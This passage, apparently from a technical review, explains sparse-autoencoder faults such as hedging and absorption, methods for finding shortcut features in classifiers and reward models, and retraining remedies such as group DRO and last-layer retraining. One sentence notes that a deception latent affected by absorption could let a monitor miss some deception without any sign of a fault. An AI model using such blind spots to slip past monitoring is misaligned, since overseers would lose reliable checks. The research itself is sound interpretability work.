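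Restricting how many latents can be active at once can also make them mix correlated features. In a model with five features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) allowed an average of 1.8 active latents when 2.0 features were present. The latents mixed in a positive amount of positively correlated features and a negative amount of negatively correlated ones, and stronger correlations led to more mixing.

### Looking for hedging in language models

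Nobody has a list of the true internal features of a language model, so the researchers needed an indirect test. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, then adding a latent for that feature should draw this part out. They trained an SAE, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and continued training both versions on the same text. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two versions in the direction that old latent *i* writes. The hedging degree is

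*h* = (1/*L*) Σ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_random δᵢ‖),

where *L* is the number of old latents. P_new keeps the part of the change that lies along the new latents, and P_random keeps the part that lies along 64 random directions. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than chance would predict.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b and on Llama-3.2-1b, a small model from Meta. Every SAE showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 latents or fewer showed much more. The total number of latents affected hedging more than the layer or the number of active latents did.

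The test has two weaknesses. First, random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because learned latents point in the directions where the activations vary most, and any change in the old latents is likely to point there too. Second, adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest SAE by half but the largest by only 0.1%, so part of the fall as SAEs get wider may come from the measure itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the study as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

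An experiment on one SAE supports the hedging explanation. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. Of the original latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", a piece of web-page code that appears in such links. This more general latent had apparently contained part of the style-sheet feature, which most often appears with "rel".

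Language models probably represent far more features than any existing SAE has latents, and most features correlate with some others. Every SAE therefore likely has some hedging, but the evidence from real models doesn't show how much it distorts a typical latent.

### Feature absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found latents that seemed to represent a general feature but were inactive in some cases where the feature was clearly present. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2b, one latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", for which the SAE had a separate latent.

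The sparsity penalty explains this. The word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could represent both facts with two latents, each with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also add the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and keep the general latent inactive. If the two directions are perpendicular and each latent writes a direction of length 1, the combined latent needs an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty.

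The researchers reproduced this with four invented features and four latents. The first feature appeared in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature appeared only together with the first, the second feature's latent learned the sum of the two features, and the first feature's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained the second. The other two latents were unaffected.

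For "short" in Gemma-2-2b, the researchers also tested whether the absorbed direction affected the model's answer. They asked the model for the word's first letter and set individual latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than zeroing any other. When they subtracted the direction of a "starts with S" probe from that latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. Unlike the probe's accuracy, this result is good evidence that the model used the direction to spell the word. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, so someone looking for latents similar to the probe could easily have dismissed it.

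Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. They measured it only on first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, so the rates may differ for other concepts. If the same happens to a latent for deception, a monitor that relies on it could miss particular kinds of deception without any sign of a fault.

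| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Relationship between features | Any correlation | One feature always comes with the other |
| Latents | Too few to give each feature its own | Enough for both features |
| Effect on a general latent | Contains part of another feature | Is inactive in some cases it should cover |
| Gets worse with | Fewer latents | More latents |

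A sparsity penalty can also favour keeping the general feature and losing the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this happens for a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. Each member's direction is the shared fruit direction plus a part of its own, of length α. Suppose *k* members appear at once and the penalty is λ for each active latent, however active it is. Using one latent per member costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using only a fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The single latent is cheaper if

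λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The shared latent can be the better option only if fruits sometimes appear together. TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, pushing the activations along the direction for a general concept like fruit changed the output about as much as pushing them along a member's direction. This test therefore shows that the family affects the output but doesn't separate the general concept from its members.

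### Nested autoencoders and the trade between faults

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption. Their latents are in a fixed order, and training adds up the losses from several versions of the SAE, which might use the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full width. The smallest version has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. If it contains a "starts with S" latent but no "short" latent, switching off the "starts with S" latent for "short" would increase its error. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs had substantially less absorption than other designs in tests on Gemma-2-2b, though they didn't solve all the problems of SAEs.

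But the smallest version is itself a narrow SAE, so it hedges. It has no latent for "short" and can reduce its error by mixing some of "short" into its "starts with S" latent. Hedging adds part of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested version's loss an adjustable weight so that the two effects could cancel.

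In a test with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, the SAE learned almost exactly the right features when the inner version had a weight of 0.25. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best weight, 0.17, the general latent still contained part of the most common specific feature and was less active than it should have been for the rarest.

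Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma-2-2b with five nested versions, the largest with 32,768 latents. Giving each version three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard matryoshka SAEs. However, SAEs with more weight on the smaller versions did better on a test of whether removing a few latents could separate two entangled concepts, such as profession and gender. The three-quarters setting did better on a related test, and the researchers could not explain the disagreement.

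Widely available tools now use Matryoshka training. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes its use in Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs with up to 262,000 latents for Google's Gemma 3 models. That width should reduce hedging in the full SAE, but the inner versions remain narrow. Researchers are also trying designs for particular kinds of correlation. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes one for negatively correlated features.

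### Tests where the true features are known

With artificial activations, researchers can compare latents with the features they should represent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like that of animals, dogs and golden retrievers. Every feature was a single direction, an assumption built into SAEs. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, because SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

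A latent's F1 score reaches 1 only if the latent is active exactly when its feature is present. None of the SAE designs tested came close to 1. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, with a peak of about 0.88, but were poor at reconstructing the activations. The design that reconstructed them best had poor F1 scores. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the latents stand for separate features.

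Strengthening the correlations generally made the SAEs better at reconstruction but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected from hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the hierarchies and the overlap between directions mattered more. The data matched the SAEs' assumptions, so real language models are probably harder for them. The result also weakens the common defence that SAEs do badly on language models only because real features are not single directions.

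Ordinary probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The data were very different from those that produced poor concept vectors in image networks. The researchers used two million labelled examples in which the added correlations were weak, so the probes had many examples of one feature without another. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes had 100 pictures each. The high score also depended on having a correct label for every feature, which the researchers had only because they created the features themselves.

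## How can a grouping nobody suspected be found?

Researchers can only use a probe or a concept vector to look for a feature that someone has already labelled. The most reliable tests of a trained model have the same limit, because the tester must start with a feature that the model might be using. Other methods can suggest features to test. They require less knowledge in advance but usually give weaker evidence.

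### Testing within known subgroups

To measure worst-group accuracy, the tester sorts the test examples by label and suspected feature, then compares accuracy across the groups. Much lower accuracy where the feature points to the wrong label suggests a shortcut. So does a score that falls when everyone in a group shares the feature, as the scores for BRAF mutations did among patients with the same MSI status. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on chest X-ray classifiers that performed acceptably overall but systematically missed disease in under-served groups.

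The groups have to be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. If a model gets 7 of 10 conflict cases right, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If it gets 70 of 100 right, the range narrows to 60–79%.

A gap between groups can also arise because some examples are harder than others. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) report results that allow a check for this. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound and paired each kind with another sound that often accompanies it. For applause, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained laughter and another on clips that didn't. Each score below is the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected, so a classifier that can't tell the two apart scores about 0.5.

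| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with the accompanying sound: tested with it → without it | Trained without the accompanying sound: tested with it → without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.83 → 0.83 |

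The researchers counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained with the accompanying sound did significantly worse when tested without it. This happened for every pair except dog and clock. The drop was largest for liquids. The clips of other sounds were identical in both tests, so the classifier must have missed about 27 more of the 50 liquid clips when the accompanying sound was absent.

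Even the classifier trained without wind did better on bird clips with wind (last column), so those clips were probably easier to recognise. This could explain about half of the 18-point fall for birds. Applause was harder to recognise under laughter, so the 7-point fall for applause probably understates the effect of the shortcut.

### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing each input with an edited copy of itself avoids this problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a score for such tests. The tester adds the suspected feature to inputs that lack it and that the model doesn't already assign to the class linked with that feature. The score is the share that the model then assigns to that class. The paper treats a model as reliant on the feature if the score is above 0.85, and as not reliant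 if it is below 0.1.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 pictures of camels on sand, but labels 180 of them as cows after a tester replaces the sand with grass. The score is 180/200, or 0.9. Cutting out the camels may have left unnatural edges, so the tester should also paste the same camels onto different sand. If the classifier labels many of those as cows too, the editing is causing the errors.

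Padding an answer to test a reward model, or replacing an alarming word in a prompt, is the same kind of test. This kind of test can be very convincing, but only for features the tester thought of and knows how to change.

### Ranking the attributes of a dataset

Many datasets record attributes of each example, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. An audit can treat each attribute as a possible shortcut before anyone trains a classifier. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this with medical images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT.

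G-AUDIT gives each attribute *A* two numbers. Let *Y* be the label, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

- **Utility** is H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*), the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label.
- **Detectability** is H(*A*) − H(*A* | *Â*), where *Â* is a prediction of the attribute by a network that sees only the input.

In the invented set of 100 photographs of cows and camels, the uncertainty about the animal is 0.97 bits. Knowing the background reduces it to 0.28 bits, so the background has a utility of 0.69 bits. G-AUDIT rescales its numbers so that a utility of 1 means the attribute determines the label. A shortcut requires both utility and detectability, because a classifier can't use an attribute that it can't detect from the input.

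It is easy to overestimate how detectable an attribute is. Pavlak and colleagues invented an attribute that had no effect on the images but often matched the diagnosis. Networks predicted it better than chance because they could recognise the diagnosis and infer the attribute from it. To avoid this overestimate, G-AUDIT trains separate predictors for malignant and benign cases. It omits this step when the label depends on the input, as when hospital measurements predict death, because training separately for each label could then create a false association.

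Pavlak and colleagues also planted visible and nearly invisible artefacts in skin images. Their test detected 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which had almost no effect on the trained classifiers.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions, 5,201 passages from medical records, and the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients. For the skin lesions, where the label was malignant or benign, the results were:

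| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could detect the original height even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. The utilities look small, so the researchers also planted a fully visible mark with about the same utility and tested classifiers on images where it pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUROC fell by about 0.2, which is a rough worst case, since few clinics would have an exactly reversed correlation.

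A better-known cue is the ruler that appears beside some lesions, which earlier studies found that classifiers use to identify melanoma. This audit did not include rulers among its attributes. In Pavlak and colleagues' audit of another skin collection, HAM10000, rulers ranked third, after image source and the patient's skin colour. Image source therefore seems a more serious concern than the ruler. Skin colour had no utility in the newer audit, despite its high rank in HAM10000, so each dataset needs its own audit.

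In the medical records, where the task was to recognise stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three versions of the task. Among the intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature.

A high rank is only a reason to investigate an attribute. Age can legitimately inform a diagnosis, so an expert has to decide which attributes are irrelevant, and someone still has to test whether a particular model uses them. The audit also can't flag rulers if nobody has recorded which images contain them.

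### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most affected a model's answer. It requires no records, so it might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to record. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2022. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class.

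When an image contained the tag, maps from a network that relied on it usually highlighted it, but so did many maps from networks that ignored it. For the dog pictures, the researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. With the simplest method, the similarity was 0.71 for a network that used the tag and 0.76 for one that didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

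The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answer for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| Help provided | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
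| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw how important named concepts were to the classifier clearly rejected it. Showing a concept's importance this way requires someone to name the suspected concept beforehand.

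Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how the earlier paper measured similarity. In their test, one of its measures gave maps of pure noise a score of 0.965, where a perfect map scored 1. They instead trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it used a shortcut. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. Explanations therefore contain evidence that people often can't see. But training the classifier required many networks already known to have the shortcut, so it can't simply be used to find an unknown shortcut.

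Several later tests also planted the shortcut in advance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that maps highlighted a planted patch more strongly as it became more common in training. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), as networks came to rely on a planted shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the importance assigned to real concepts. The two measures had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. These results show that maps can track a known shortcut, but not that someone who did not already suspect it would notice it.

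Combining many maps may work better than reading them one at a time. An earlier method, SpRAy, sorts the maps for a whole dataset into clusters so that a person can look for recurring strategies. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps when the cues are unknown and vary between images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of three models with a statistical test. Methods based on position should work best for marks that appear in the same place, and would probably have more trouble finding a blur that follows the outline of each object.

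### Turning explanations into words

Bolaños and colleagues describe the important parts of many inputs in words, so that a recurring sound can stand out wherever it occurs in a clip. Their method has four steps:

1. Silence or add noise to different tenths of a second in a clip, and use the changes in the classifier's output to estimate how much each part matters.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip, silence the rest, and have six audio-language models describe what remains.
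3. Give a text model the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and have it list five recurring concepts that distinguish the class. Repeat this for each of the six audio models.
4. Keep the concepts that appear for at least three of the six.

A person then reads the list. These lists clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. For the classifier trained on applause with laughter, the list contained "laughter" and "applause", and other lists identified speech as a shortcut for cars and for liquids. The list for birds was vaguer. It contained "continuous sound" instead of wind, so someone would have had to listen to the clips. The list for dogs did not include a clock, but that classifier had not learned the shortcut.

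The paper reports no false alarms, but that result is based on only one shortcut that wasn't learned and five classifiers trained without the planted sounds. Only planted sounds could count as false alarms. For one of those five classifiers, the list for applause contained "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Many of the clips contained crowds, so crowd noise may be a real shortcut that nobody planted. The "explosion" was probably a misidentified burst of applause. Nobody tested whether the classifier relied on either sound, so a user would have to investigate both.

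Requiring agreement removes some errors of this kind, but it can also discard a correct answer. For example, only one of the six audio models identified the wind.

### Stating a reward model's preferences

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's score. Given two answers to the same prompt, it suggests what the higher-scoring one does more of, such as restating the question. A second language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He and colleagues then trained the first model to prefer proposals that pass.

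After this training, 38% to 48% of proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, so more than half were still wrong or at least unconfirmed. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for proposals from GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. If any rise or fall counts, an edit that changed scores at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time, so one pass is weak evidence, and a behaviour that passes on many different pairs is a much better candidate.

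To look for biases, the researchers applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and merging the results, they identified six behaviours that might earn a higher score without improving the answer:

- repeating the same content at greater length;
- using more formal or technical language;
- restating details that the user had provided;
- mentioning related uses that the user had not asked about;
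- giving advice in firmer or more urgent wording;
- adding precise estimates of uncertainty.

These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and nobody had to list them beforehand. But a behaviour that occurs in 1% of pairs would be absent from a random sample of 50 pairs about 60% of the time.

The edits can also change more than they should. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the lower-scoring answer confusingly suggested that cattle have wings. To test a preference for direct answers, the editing model added a statement that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The new answer was more direct but also clearer about the facts. Two AI judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10, but one judge was the model that wrote the edits.

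A behaviour that passes the tests may not be a bias, since some behaviours, such as stating correct facts, should raise a score. He and colleagues used another language model to help select the behaviours unrelated to quality. If that model also mistakes formal language for expertise, it could remove a real bias from the list. Wang and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite, likewise have language models propose biases and test them in repeated rounds.

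### Searching preference data with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help find candidate groupings inside a model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) ran a reward model with a built-in SAE on a collection of preference pairs. GPT-4o described each latent based on the text that activated it, and the researchers sorted the latents by whether they correlated with human preference. One positive latent responded to structured, analytical text, and another to ethical considerations.

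*SparseRM* (2025) selected the latents in a Gemma model that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The latents' descriptions included "negation or disagreement", "wrong, untrue remarks" and "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The paper takes such latents as evidence that the model judges correctness. But truthful answers to these questions often deny a false assumption, so a negation latent could separate the answers without tracking whether they are correct. Testing the latents on true answers without negation and false answers with it would help distinguish these explanations.

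A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest features that nobody listed, but a latent's correlation with preference doesn't show that it affects the score. The latent's description may also be wrong, especially if the SAE has mixed correlated features.

### False alarms, cost and reliance on language models

The methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to choose one based on what is already known and which errors would be easiest to catch.

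| Method | Needed beforehand | Likely false alarm | Main cost | Judgement by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup test | A suspect, recorded for each example | One group is harder for another reason | Labels and enough conflict cases | None |
| Changing one feature | A suspect and a way to edit it | The edit changes something else | Careful edits | None, unless it writes the edits |
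| G-AUDIT | Recorded attributes | The attribute is relevant, or the model ignores it | Predictors for each attribute | None |
| Attribution maps | Inputs that contain the shortcut | The map marks something the model ignores | People's time | None |
| Audio method | Clips from each class | Misheard or harmless background sounds | Many altered clips and six audio models | Describes and groups the sounds |
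| RewardExplainer | Scored pairs of answers | Real quality, or a side effect of an edit | Training, edits and repeated scoring | Proposes, edits and filters |
| SAE latents | Preference data and a trained SAE | A correlated or misdescribed latent | Training the SAE and checking latents | Usually describes the latents |

G-AUDIT takes fairly little work for a team that will train many models on the same data, because the team needs to run it only once for each dataset and task. RewardExplainer takes more work to set up, but the trained explainer can propose reasons for new pairs without repeating all the edits. Using several language models, as the audio method does, catches isolated mistakes but not a bias that the models share. People who haven't seen the model's description should therefore check a few of the suspected groupings, using examples that no language model has rewritten.

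### Building the missing conflict cases

Accuracy can't show which of two features a model uses unless the test set includes cases where the features conflict. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that test sets often share the correlations of the training data. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* compared the usual evaluations with results on outside data, using 13 clinical datasets covering 207,487 patients. The usual evaluations overestimated accuracy by 20% on average, which the paper attributes to hidden shortcuts from how the data were collected.

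Some of the methods above already create conflict cases. Silencing everything in a clip except the laughter shows how a classifier responds to laughter without applause. However, a mostly silent clip is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may respond differently to ordinary recordings. Bolaños and colleagues were able to make a more realistic test because their source collection had detailed labels for the sounds in each clip, so they could find clips with applause but no laughter.

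Co-occurring features are often easier to separate in text than in tissue images. A person can write a short correct answer and a long wrong one, or a polite refusal and a polite agreement, and check that each pair differs as intended. In a tissue image, nobody knows how to change a tumour's BRAF status while keeping every sign of microsatellite instability the same. Researchers have to find patients whose tumours have a BRAF mutation or microsatellite instability but not both. For rare combinations, they may have to pool cases from many hospitals, whose different scanners and staining methods can introduce new correlations.

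## How can a learned grouping be undone?

A developer who finds an unwanted grouping can retrain the model, edit it, or change how the next model learns. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must know. Some need conflict cases with the spurious feature labelled, and others need conflict cases but don't require anyone to have identified them. A few need only a person who can recognise or describe the spurious feature. Most of the standard methods date from 2019 to 2024, and newer papers use them as baselines.

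### Giving rare cases more weight

If the group of every training example (its combination of class label and spurious feature) is known, the simplest remedy is to sample all groups equally often. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2019, adjusts the weights during training instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

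min_θ max_*g* (1/*n*_*g*) Σ_(*i* in *g*) ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

θ stands for the model's weights, *n*_*g* is the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on one example. In the invented cow and camel photographs, the background rule gets 5% wrong overall but 100% wrong in each conflict group, while a shape rule gets 10% wrong in every group. If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training favors the background rule because its average error is lower (5% against 10%), and group DRO favors the shape rule because its worst-group error is lower (10% against 100%).

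To find the minimum, the training procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Each example then changes the model in proportion to its group's current weight.

Group DRO, which trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst group, does little by itself, because a large network can memorise its training examples. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so no worst group is left to correct. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and sex is the spurious feature, group DRO with the usual settings reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger, which prevented memorisation. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, which gave up accuracy on the rare group to do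 well on the common ones.

Small groups also generalise worse. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test pictures by 15.4 points for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and by 1.0 point for the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*_*g* to each group's loss, where *n*_*g* is the number of training pictures in the group. With *C* = 2, which worked best in validation, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

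The table compares worst-group accuracies after tuning. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they often appear in contradictions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
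| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO on the images. But it did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last row of the table comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who in 2022 got similar results without retraining most of the network. Their method has four steps:

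1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. Freeze it and discard its last layer, which turns activations into scores for each label.
3. Take held-out examples with known groups, cut every group to the size of the smallest, and train a new last layer on them. An L1 penalty lets it drop activations that it doesn't need.
4. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

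In their experiments, the network scored 74.9% in the worst group of Waterbirds after ordinary training, and the new last layer raised this to 92.9%. A last layer can only combine the activations it receives, so it can't recover a bird's shape if the frozen layers have lost it. The original network must therefore have represented the birds well enough to classify them, while its last layer gave too much weight to the background. In the earlier invented example, a cow's shape adds 2 points towards "cow" and sand takes away 3, so reducing the effect of sand to 1 point would correct the answer.

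Retraining the last layer doesn't work equally well for every feature. When the shape and texture of an object indicate different classes, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such pictures gives 81.4%. Both changes also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, from 76.0% to 65.1% with a new last layer and to 60.3% with a new network.

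*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer re-training on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's evidence that about a third of the damage from skewed training on Waterbirds happened before the last layer.

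### Using the model's own errors

Labelling the background of every picture is expensive, and labelling every person mentioned in an online comment is more so. If the training data contain conflict cases that nobody has marked, a model that relies on the shortcut will reveal many of them by getting them wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method on this idea. They train a first model for a short time and collect the set *E* of training examples that it misclassifies. They then train a second model to minimise

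λ Σ_(*i* in *E*) ℓᵢ + Σ_(*i* not in *E*) ℓᵢ,

where λ is how many times each error counts. The first model has to stop early, since with enough training it would memorise the conflict cases and leave *E* empty.

In the invented photographs, a first model that follows the background gets only the five conflict cases wrong. If λ is 20, those five count as 100 examples, alongside the 95 ordinary ones. The background rule is then right on only 95 of 195, or 49%, while the shape rule is still right on about 90%.

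Across four datasets, the second model's worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than that of ordinary training, which closed 75% of the gap to group DRO, but its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The method doesn't distinguish conflict cases from examples misclassified for other reasons. A cow photograph mislabeled "camel" would also enter *E* and count twenty times.

Independent evidence supports the idea that errors indicate conflict cases. Dharmasiri and colleagues scored training examples by how far a model's predicted probabilities were from the label. On all five datasets they compared, this score identified conflict cases much better than chance. They also used a pretrained network to score how unusual each example was, but those scores were close to chance on the three more realistic datasets.

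In 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues developed a more restricted correction called MARLA. They train a network on 80% of the training data and run it on the remaining 20%. If the network gives the true label of example *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, that example gets a weight proportional to

e^(γ(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

With γ = 5, for instance, an example whose true label gets a probability of 0.1 weighs about 55 times as much as one whose true label gets 0.9. The method then finds the *k* directions in which the weighted activations vary most. If *f*(*x*) is the network's original list of scores and *e*(*x*) its activations before the last layer, the corrected scores are

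*f*(*x*) + *A*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*e*(*x*).

The columns of *V* are the *k* directions. Training changes only *A*, which starts at zero, so it can adjust only how the network uses those directions.

The restriction seems to matter. When training could change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy was 82.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.1% for MARLA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it was 56.4%, compared with 75.3%. In simulated data where each of *K* minority groups needed its own direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only once *k* reached *K*. Directions chosen without the weights didn't help at any *k*.

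MARLA doesn't need anyone to label the conflict cases, but the data must still contain some. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. Like last-layer retraining, MARLA can't recover a feature that the network never learned, and wrong labels can cause errors.

### When the training data contain no conflict cases

When features are perfectly correlated, there are no rare cases to emphasise. One response is to train several classifiers that follow different rules and let a person choose among them. This is closely related to Armstrong's proposal to use unlabelled pictures of digits to find out which features vary separately.

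Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, and a developer also has unlabelled photographs from a place where the animals stand on both. The developer trains two classifiers that must both be right on the labelled photographs and must disagree on the unlabelled ones. In a version that Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in 2022, the penalty for agreement on an unlabelled photograph is

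−log(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for "cow". If both are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20. The easiest way to keep the penalty low may be for one classifier to follow the animal and the other the background. A person then looks at some photographs on which they disagree, such as a cow on sand, and keeps the classifier that is right.

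For this to work, the unlabelled photographs have to contain enough conflict cases. If most of them show cows on grass, the penalty also pushes the classifiers to disagree about those photographs, which makes at least one classifier wrong. The classifiers could also differ in some other way, such as one relying on grass and another on camera traces, which would leave the person with no good classifier to choose.

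*SHIFT*, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), needs no conflict cases at all. It relies on a person's judgement about the model's internal features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers then took these steps:

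1. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the latents that most affected the classifier's accuracy, which gave 67.
2. They read the text on which each latent was most active and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
3. They set those 55 latents to zero.
4. As an optional step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

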